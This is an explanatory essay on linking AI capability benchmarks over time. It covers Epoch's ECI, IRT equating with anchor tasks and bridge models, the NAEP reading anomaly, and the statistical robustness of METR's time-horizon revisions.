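Epoch AI puts the models from the SWE-bench example 43 ECI points apart, with Claude 2 at 119.5 (90% interval 113.4 to 123.8) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). On WeirdML, the equation predicts scores of about 11% for Claude 2 and 80% for Fable 5. On ARC-AGI, it predicts 0.4% and 97%. The size in percentage points of the same ECI gap therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

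These values can change because Epoch fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.3 points in the 2025 version of the index and has since grown to 5.1, after changes to the data, the fitting method and the treatment of settings.

### What benchmark averages hide

Ho and colleagues worked with averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions, and they preferred to cover a wide range of tasks. As a result, the weight of each question depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. In their fit, a model's average over MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions is one data point, and so is its average over the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. If MMLU had been published as two benchmarks of similar difficulty, it would have counted roughly twice, with no new information.

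Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that users choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to those they trust, and they call for a version of the method based on individual questions. The ECI's separate noise levels don't solve the problem, because the model would still treat the two halves of a split benchmark as independent tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also lists benchmark averages among its limitations, and it has even less data to link its tests, with only 6% of its table filled.

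Averages are also a poor guide to the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which most models score close to zero. With a slope of 2, a score of 2% puts a model 1.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 1% puts it 2.3 units below. That one-point difference moves the estimate by 0.35 units, compared with 0.02 units for one point near 50%. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and they show wide error bars for those estimates. If a benchmark's difficulty is overestimated, the ability of the first model to do well on it may be overestimated too, until more scores come in.

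Epoch now includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This makes the estimates for models more reliable, but a new benchmark can still enter the fit when nearly all its scores are at the bottom of the range.

### Scores from different setups

The method has no separate term for the setup. Epoch itself ran five of the benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone study with consistent setups, but the other scores came from outside sources that generally used different scaffolds for different models. If a scaffold raises a model's score, the increase can only appear in the fit as higher model capability, lower benchmark difficulty or noise.

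Such differences can be large even on a simple question-and-answer test. According to Epoch AI, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a reported score of 65% on GPQA Diamond but averaged 55% over 16 of Epoch's own runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in setup but can't identify them, since testers often don't report their prompts. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, ten points in that range equal 0.21 units of capability, or about four and a half months of progress by leading models. Models in the study average about seven scores each, so one unusual score will normally have a smaller effect, but averaging won't help if most of a model's scores are wrong in the same direction.

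Ho and colleagues reply that users can pick benchmarks with better-controlled setups. They also left out scores from scaffolds built for a single benchmark, such as the many agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Developers may publish only their most flattering scores, so Epoch adds its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which appear regardless of how well a model does.

Ho and colleagues tested indirectly for inflated scores by estimating capability separately from benchmarks that major developers had reported and benchmarks they hadn't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This gives some reassurance about selective reporting and training for the test. It doesn't show whether testers elicited the abilities of old and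 new models equally well, because under-elicitation could affect both groups of benchmarks.

According to the paper's appendix, one of its checks accounts for the evaluation setup, but none of the five checks that follow does so. The study therefore doesn't measure the problem in the bridge-model example, although Epoch AI acknowledges in its own summary that capability estimates can vary with how testers evaluate the models.

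### The case for question-level data

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should normally publish each model's response to each question, along with the question, the score and the test conditions. Testers already produce this information but usually discard it after calculating the average score. To show that sharing it is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

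Individual responses can reveal problems with test questions that an average score would hide. The paper examined 567 MMLU questions using the answers of 66 models released before November 2023. On some questions, models that did well on the rest of the test were no more likely than other models to answer correctly, or were less likely. On bAbI Task 15, which is meant to test basic deduction, the questions fell into three groups that matched the correct answers ("sheep", "wolf", and "mouse" or "cat") almost perfectly. Some models may have favored certain animals.

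Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, are faulty, and that removing them moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among eleven models. But they also report that its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%, and removing 8.8% of the questions could raise it only to 88.7%, even if the model had failed every one of them. Either something else also changed or the figures are wrong. The faulty questions are a good reason to look beyond averages, but the change in rank is weak evidence of how much they matter.

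Publishing all this may result in models being trained on the test questions. According to the 2026 paper, developers can filter known questions out of their training data, outsiders can use the responses to look for signs of memorization, and testers can delay publication or restrict access. Publishing also takes extra work. Testers don't have to run the models again, but someone has to convert, check and store the responses they already have. The paper acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive would take sustained effort.

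Question-level data would fix the arbitrary weighting of benchmarks and let researchers estimate discrimination for each question instead of assuming that an average captures it. The tests would still need something in common, such as models that took both. The paper warns that its difficulty figures for MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, aren't comparable, because one set is based on older models and the other on newer ones.

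For comparisons across years, the most useful part of OpenEval may be its record of the setup. Each entry stores the exact input and the model's configuration, so a researcher can check whether a bridge model ran under similar conditions on both tests. The answers alone often don't show this. If a poor scaffold lowers the bridge model's log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every hard question, no statistical model can distinguish its answers from those of a well-elicited model facing harder questions. Someone would have to run the bridge model again with a better scaffold to find out.

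## Anchor tasks and re-run models

Exam boards write new questions every year because old ones leak, but they need this year's scores to mean the same as last year's. To link the two exams, they either have comparable people take both or repeat some of the old questions in the new exam. AI researchers can do the same with *bridge models*, which are run on both tests, and *anchor tasks*, which appear in both.

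Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes the main ways to collect the data, and two of the three carry over to AI:

| Design | In schools | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | The same students take both exams | The same models run on both benchmarks |
| Equivalent groups | Each student gets one exam or the other at random | No real counterpart, since models aren't random draws from one population |
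| Anchor test | Different groups take different exams that share some questions | Old models run on the old benchmark, new models on the new one, and some tasks appear in both |

The single-group design is the simplest, but students get tired, and practice on one exam may help them with the other. A model has neither problem if every run starts afresh, so the design suits AI better than it suits schools. However, it requires a working copy of the old model. Without one, testers have to rely on anchor tasks, and they need a record of the old model's result on each task, not just its average over the whole benchmark.

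Moses uses *equating* only for the strictest kind of link between two exams, after which it should not matter to anyone which exam they take. The exams must measure the same thing equally reliably and under the same conditions, including instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids. The score conversion must also be the same for every subgroup and work in both directions. For an AI model, those conditions cover most of the setup, so a benchmark from 2023 and one from 2026 will rarely qualify. AI researchers can still link them, but the link will be weaker than the one between two editions of a college entrance exam.

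### Putting two scales together

When researchers fit an IRT model to each test separately, each fit has its own zero and unit. They often set the average test-taker's ability to 0 and one standard deviation of ability to 1. The same task then looks easier in a fit to newer models, because the average newer model is stronger. The National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999) compares test scales to temperature scales, which are also somewhat arbitrary. To convert between two fits, researchers multiply by one number and add another, as they would to convert between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

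The *mean-sigma* method gets those two numbers from the difficulties of the anchor tasks:

C_old = A × C_new + B, where A = σ_old / σ_new and B = μ_old − A × μ_new

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the anchor tasks' difficulties in each fit. Difficulties convert the same way as abilities, and each discrimination is divided by A.

Suppose three anchor tasks have these (invented) difficulties:

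| Anchor task | In the old fit | In the new fit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | −1.5 |
| Medium | 1 | −1 |
| Hard | 2 | −0.5 |

The tasks are twice as far apart in the old fit as in the new one, so A is 2, and B is 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3. A new model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 2 × 0.5 + 3 = 4 on the old one.

Now suppose the answer to the hard task leaked before the new models were trained, and its difficulty in the new fit came out at −1.5 instead of −0.5. A rises to 3.5, B rises to 5.6, and the same new model's estimated ability rises to 7.4, nearly double the estimate without the leak. A real link would use more than three anchors, so each would affect the result less, but an anchor that became easier for reasons unrelated to ability would still make new models look better than they are.

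Mean-sigma also ignores discrimination and is sensitive to badly estimated difficulties. If almost every model failed a task, one fit might estimate its difficulty at 5 and another at 8. The method treats those three units as a real difference between the scales, although a model of ability 0 has less than a 1% chance of success either way.

*Characteristic-curve* methods avoid this by comparing predictions instead of parameters. For each level of ability, they add up the chances of success on all the anchor tasks to get the number a model at that level should solve. This produces one curve from the old fit's parameters and another from the new fit's parameters after conversion. The methods then choose the A and B that bring the two curves closest together, usually by minimizing the squared gaps between them. The poorly estimated task hardly matters because it adds almost nothing to either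 curve, but a leaked task still distorts the conversion because it changes the new curve.

Researchers can also skip the conversion and fit all the results together, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. The shared tasks or models then put the results on a common scale. This is convenient, but it can hide a bad anchor that would have stood out in a comparison of two separate fits.

### What an anchor needs

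According to Moses, the long-standing advice is to use at least 20 anchor questions or 20% of the test. The anchors should cover the same content as the whole test, be of similar average difficulty and appear in similar positions in both versions. Test-takers also have to try equally hard on them. Moses recommends checking each anchor for groups that do unexpectedly well or badly on it.

Anchors for AI also have to fall within the range of both sets of models. A task that every 2023 model failed and every 2026 model passes gives very little information about how far apart they are. With progress this fast, few tasks will suit models three years apart, so a long comparison usually needs a chain of links, and errors build up along it. If five links each have an independent standard error of 0.1 units, the chain's standard error is about 0.22 units, but if all five are off by 0.1 in the same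 direction, the total error is 0.5 units. Kim, Gao and Kim (2021) raise a similar concern about a national licensing exam, where changes in how questions function may accumulate over the years.

A question's difficulty can change even when its wording stays the same. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* gives the example of a question about acid rain that a US science test repeated between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had become better at science. Other questions get harder as their content becomes outdated. Similarly, an anchor task can become easier for AI models if their training data contains its answer or many similar tasks, and a coding task can become outdated if the software it depends on changes.

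The usual defense is to stop using an anchor once its difficulty has changed much more than that of the others. The US program did this in 1994 with three of the 195 reading questions in its long-term test, treating them as new questions. But researchers can only judge an anchor against the other anchors. If the whole set has leaked, all the tasks get easier together, and the result looks like a gain in ability. Kolen similarly points out that dropping questions that have shifted makes it hard to separate a change in students from a change in the questions.

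Even a secret and up-to-date anchor can fail if testers present it differently.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The acid rain question comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American students to track their achievement over time. Its 1986 reading test used questions from 1984. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) recounts that the estimated performance of 17-year-olds dropped so sharply that officials didn't believe it. Scores for 9-year-olds fell by less, and scores for 13-year-olds rose slightly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that officials asked test publishers and state testing offices whether other exams had shown a similar decline, and none had.

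*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the changes NAEP had made to its procedures, but the existing data weren't enough to estimate their effect because the students and the procedures had changed together. AI scores present the same problem when only the first and last survive, because both the model and its setup have changed.

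A government panel led by Haertel also examined the procedures. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and had more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weak readers most. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because a temporary rise in dropouts could have removed some weaker 17-year-olds from the sample. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast.

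NAEP settled most of this in 1988 by giving the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of students from that same year, so a difference between the two sets of scores had to come from the tests. The final report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), found that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, as *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported. The large drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. So Chall may have been right that there was some real decline, but a change in teaching methods is a poor explanation for one that disappeared within two years.

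Haertel says much of the problem came from changes in where questions appeared in the test booklets and which questions surrounded them, though nobody may ever fully understand it. The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

NAEP took that advice further than most AI testers have. Its technical documentation, *Context Effects*, explains that NAEP keeps questions in fixed blocks and uses identical booklets and timings to measure change. It also prefers to link tests through equivalent samples of people rather than through shared questions, because using shared questions assumes that a question measures the same thing wherever it appears. This is an argument for bridge models over anchor tasks, since putting an old task in a new scaffold changes its context at least as much as moving it to a different page of a booklet.

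NAEP was used to detect small changes over two years, whereas AI scores sometimes rise by tens of points in one year, so the comparison has limits. A context effect that would make a school trend unreliable may hardly matter to the claim that 2026 models are better than 2023 models, but it matters much more when estimating whether progress has sped up by a fifth.

NAEP has also shown that a planned change can go smoothly. In 2004 it needed to modernize its long-term test, which still used recorded instructions to keep students at the same pace. It ran the old and new versions side by side, found that they differed by only a few points, and reported both on the existing scale.

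### METR changes its tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced the original version of its time horizon measurements, TH1, with a new version called TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and ended up with 228 instead of 170. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take humans, and 13 got both. That leaves 102 tasks that were the same in both versions, or 45% of the new suite, which is well above the 20% guideline for anchors. They probably aren't representative, though. METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, so the unchanged tasks are likely to be shorter on average. (Only five of those 31 have measured human times. The other times are estimates.)

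METR measures a task's difficulty by human time, not from the models' results, so it didn't need the shared tasks as anchors to set its scale. Instead, it re-ran 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 estimates, this time on the new suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold's tool commands.

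METR lists seven leading models with estimates from both versions:

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These figures are from January. On 3 March, METR corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

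Most TH1.1 estimates lie within the TH1 confidence intervals, and the additional long tasks make the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 and is 2.3 times the estimate under TH1.1. But estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, which makes the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024.

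METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1 than under TH1, but 20% is roughly how much shorter the doubling time became. The growth rate, which is the inverse of the doubling time, rose by 26%. Time horizons grew 4.6-fold a year under TH1 and 6.9-fold under TH1.1.

The change seems to come from the revised values rather than from the slightly different sets of models in the two trends. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons of just the seven models above gives a doubling time of 174 days with the TH1 values and 138 days with the TH1.1 values, again a 26% rise in the growth rate. Using the new values for only the two versions of GPT-4 would cut the doubling time from 174 days to 146, which accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent speedup. Those revisions have a large effect because a change of two to five minutes in GPT-4's time horizon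 is large on a logarithmic scale.

The new doubling time is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, while the two suites have many tasks in common and should give closer estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the trend it is estimating has itself changed a little. METR reasonably considers the new suite better and worth the change, but because the trend being measured has changed, the 26% isn't evidence that progress sped up.

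### Splicing in the oldest models

The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days under TH1 and 197 under TH1.1. However, METR had no TH1.1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their TH1 values in both trends, which made the early end of the line identical. If a new run had lowered the estimates for those models as it did for GPT-4, the long-term trend would have become steeper too. Combining the two sets of estimates also creates a break between GPT-3.5, measured on the old tasks, and GPT-4, measured on the new ones. METR found that the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well.

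Could a link have converted the missing values? The mean-sigma formula works on bridge models as well as on anchor tasks, with the logarithms of their time horizons in place of difficulties. Applied to the seven models in the table, it gives:

TH1.1 horizon ≈ 0.33 × (TH1 horizon)^1.27, in minutes

GPT-4o isn't one of the seven, so it can be used to test the formula. METR had estimated 9.2 minutes for it on the old tasks. The formula converts this to 5.6 minutes, and METR's run on the new tasks gave 5, with an interval from 3 to 10. Without the two GPT-4 versions, a formula based only on the five models from 2025 predicts 9.7 minutes, because those five don't show that weaker models did worse on the new tasks than on the old ones.

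The conversion is rough even with all seven models. It turns Opus 4.5's 289 minutes into 447, but the measured value was 320. It might be adequate for a model like Grok 4, whose 109 minutes would become 129, because there are both weaker and stronger bridge models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are much weaker than any of the bridge models, so converting their values would be guesswork.

### Old software and new software

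METR changed something else at the same time. It had been running its tests on Vivaria, software that it built in 2023, and it moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To find out how much this mattered, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both, and three of them on the new tasks in both. The estimates are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
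|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not compared | Not compared |

The models and tasks are the same in each pair of columns, so any difference must come from the software, the scaffold and prompts used with it, or chance. METR compared each model's scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks under Vivaria. With five comparisons at the 5% level, chance would produce two or more such results only about 2% of the time. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, and that Vivaria's scaffold happened to produce slightly better performance.

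There was no sign that particular tasks caused the difference between Vivaria and Inspect scores. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher under Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. Chance alone could easily produce that many among 170 tasks.

METR attributes only a small share of the changes between TH1 and TH1.1 to the software, and results from the three models tested on both task sets with both versions of the software mostly support this. For o3, changing the tasks first raises the estimate from 94 minutes to 116, and changing the software then adds 3. Changing the software first lowers the estimate to 78, and the new tasks then raise it to 119. The tasks have the larger effect in both orders, although the new software seems to lower o3's estimate on the old tasks and not on the new ones. That difference may be noise, since the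 intervals are as wide as 49 to 171 minutes.

Even a modest effect from the evaluation software can distort a trend if it differs between models. On the same set of older tasks, the time horizon grew 31-fold from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 under Vivaria and 45-fold under Inspect, though neither figure supports strong conclusions.

The comparison also leaves out the most useful models, the two GPT-4 versions from 2023. The oldest of its five models is GPT-4o, from May 2024, so it doesn't directly test how the software affected either GPT-4 version. METR ran the March version on the new tasks in Vivaria, shortly before the model became unavailable, so its 35% drop can't come from the move to Inspect. The 57% drop for the November version and the 55% rise for GPT-5 may both include a software effect. Since METR chose both systems itself at about the same time, comparing them can't show how much better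 an old model would do with a larger budget or a scaffold tuned for it.

### Planning a link

Most of these gaps come from linking two tests after the fact. Planning a new benchmark as the successor to an old one can avoid many of them with modest extra effort.

A good share of the tasks should stay exactly as they were, with the same instructions, limits and scoring. If testers need to fix a task, they can keep the flawed version for linking scores across years and use the corrected one for everything else. The shared tasks should include long and hard ones, because the newest models still differ on those. Publishing the results for each task also helps, because other researchers can then drop an anchor that turns out to have leaked and see what changes.

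The bridge models need to cover a wide range of ability, as the GPT-4o example shows, and ideally come from several developers. Running each model on both sets of tasks in both setups separates the effect of the tasks from that of the setup. METR did this for three models. Adding a weak model and a very strong one would have helped more than adding another from the middle. At least one bridge model should have downloadable weights, so that testers can still run it when the next benchmark is released.

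Kolen discusses running an old test alongside its replacement for several rounds in case the link between them is bad. The 1990 report on the reading anomaly likewise recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. That is slow for AI, where a benchmark may saturate before its second round. METR called the TH1.1 suite nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

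The tightest constraint on re-running an old model is the date when its company withdraws it. OpenAI's upcoming shutdowns include GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o, all of which METR has used as bridge models. A tester who is still writing the next set of tasks can run these models on a draft before they shut down and record the full setup, then run a newer model on both the draft and the finished version.

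## Fixing task difficulty from outside the models

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, so it could change more than half of its task suite in January 2026 without starting a new scale. Item response theory (IRT) instead estimates difficulty from the same results used to score the models.

That inference is circular, because a task counts as hard when capable models fail it and a model counts as capable when it solves hard tasks. The circularity is harmless if the Rasch model is exactly right, since any group of AI models would then give the same gaps in difficulty between tasks. In practice, different groups give different gaps, because developers train models more on some kinds of work than on others.

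Suppose the models of 2023 solve a coding task and a legal task half the time each. The models of 2026, after years of training on code, solve the coding task 95% of the time but the legal task still only half the time. The two tasks are equally hard in a fit to the 2023 results, but the legal task is 2.9 logits harder in a fit to the 2026 results, though neither task has changed. The measured gain from 2023 to 2026 is 2.9 logits if the coding task's difficulty is held fixed and zero if the legal task's is.

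METR's scale rates two tasks that each take a person an hour as equally difficult, whatever year the models are from. Models still improve more on some one-hour tasks than others, but that appears as scatter in the newer models' results and doesn't change the scale. Because METR fits each model separately, adding a new model doesn't change older models' horizons either, whereas on the ECI one new result can change every score.

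Sometimes a particular group of models shapes a benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, points out that the creators of Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions against the best language models of the time. Low early scores on such a test partly reflect that selection.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

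Kwa and colleagues timed software engineers, machine learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists as they attempted METR's tasks. The more than 800 attempts they used took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks in the first suite, they had no usable times and relied on researchers' estimates.

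Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. Models' average success fell steadily as the human time increased, and the logarithm of that time explained about four-fifths of the variation in average success.

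To turn a model's results into a horizon, METR fits this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the two-parameter IRT formula, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But t is known before any model is tested, and β varies by model instead of by task.

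Take a model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1. With natural logarithms, its odds of success are simply 120 divided by the task's length in minutes:

| Task length | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The horizon at any success rate q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. At 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so lowering the slope from 1 to 0.8 would reduce the 80% horizon to 21 minutes and leave the 50% horizon at two hours.

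Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. From 2019 to early 2025 the two horizons grew at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same curve to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It also considers a simpler rule, in which each extra minute a task takes a human multiplies a model's chance of success by the same factor. Under that rule, every model's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. The fraction is smaller in METR's data, so success on its tasks fades more gradually than the rule predicts.

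### Whose time

Rating tasks by how long they take people, rather than by how models score on them, makes the ratings depend on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues used issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

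If every task time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. An error that differs between short and long tasks does distort the doubling time. Suppose a model's horizon grows from 10 to 80 minutes of maintainers' time, which is three doublings. If contractors need 18 times as long as maintainers on the short tasks and 5 times as long on the long ones, the horizon measured in contractors' time grows from 180 to 400 minutes, or just over one doubling.

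Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, which includes engineers' estimates of how long each fix would take. Based on those estimates, time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates, which assume a maintainer who knows the code, are too low, especially for the easier tasks.

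### What moves a horizon

The statistical analysis also adds uncertainty. Barry tried several reasonable changes to it in a March 2026 research note for METR. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focused on errors in the human times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a penalty on steep slopes | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Barry |
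| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Barry |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Barry |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for leading models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible | Barry |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Shifting all human times by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

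The penalty was the regularization mistake that METR corrected on 3 March. It made every fitted curve too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which lengthened the horizons of strong models. The horizons of weak models became shorter. The mistake therefore made the latest horizons too long and the trend slightly too steep.

The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. The logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the whole fit. Barry changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, as expected from a steeper curve.

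Barry also tested how well each curve predicted results on families of related tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models predicted them best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

The human times are also noisy. Barry calculates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow the first factor to about 1.65, but most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times. The longest entries in any noisy list are likely to be overestimates, and a model gets too much credit for solving a "20-hour" task that really takes 10. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise.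 The resulting range is wide, which is a reason for caution about the method.

ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, and people who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so the true task lengths are greater than METR's figures. Applying both this correction and Barry's central estimate for noise would leave a leading model's horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher. It is somewhat reassuring that the two corrections nearly cancel, though both are uncertain.

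The doubling time is much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Most of these errors multiply old and new horizons by similar amounts, and multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. This would compress the top of the scale, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

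### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR's formula treats each doubling of human time, t, as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log t with a spline f(log t), a flexible curve that never decreases. All the models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

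In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that a spline would be better than the two-parameter curve, but that METR wanted methods people could easily understand. Barry then tried a separate spline for each model, but these did no better than the shared-slope curve. When all models share one spline, every model's results help determine its shape.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version gives each task its own difficulty:

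difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect covers related tasks that are all harder or easier than expected from their length, and the task effect covers anything specific to one task. The model's chance of success then depends on its ability and the task's resulting difficulty, with the same slope for all models, as in the Rasch model.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. This means a typical 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a typical 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

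To check whether the bend improved predictions on unseen tasks, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both their splines were more accurate than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

GPT-4's horizon, at about 4 minutes, is in this flat region. A small change in measured ability there changes the horizon a lot, which may partly explain why GPT-4's estimate shifted so much between TH1 and TH1.1. A trend that starts from GPT-4 therefore starts from one of the least certain points on the scale.

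Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities from their own fit. The two sets were almost identical after rescaling, and METR's figures were closer to these abilities than to Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons. METR's straight line may track ability well but convert it into minutes badly. If so, equal multiples on METR's chart are close to equal steps in ability, but a label such as "4 minutes" shouldn't be taken literally.

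That reading partly defeats the purpose of the outside scale, because those abilities and the flat region both come from the models' results. For a later generation of models, trained differently, 25-minute tasks might be much harder than 3-minute ones, and f would need fitting again. Tasks can be labeled using human time alone, but checking how well those labels match difficulty for AI requires models' results.

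### Few tasks at some lengths

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the horizons of 2025 depended on very few tasks. Leading models then had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original data had only 14 tasks of that length. Six of those took two to four hours, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests. Since METR had published the topics, a developer could raise a model's horizon by training on such contests, perhaps unintentionally.

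Running each task more often doesn't help much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent given the task's length. Eight runs of one task therefore provide far less information than single runs of eight different tasks.

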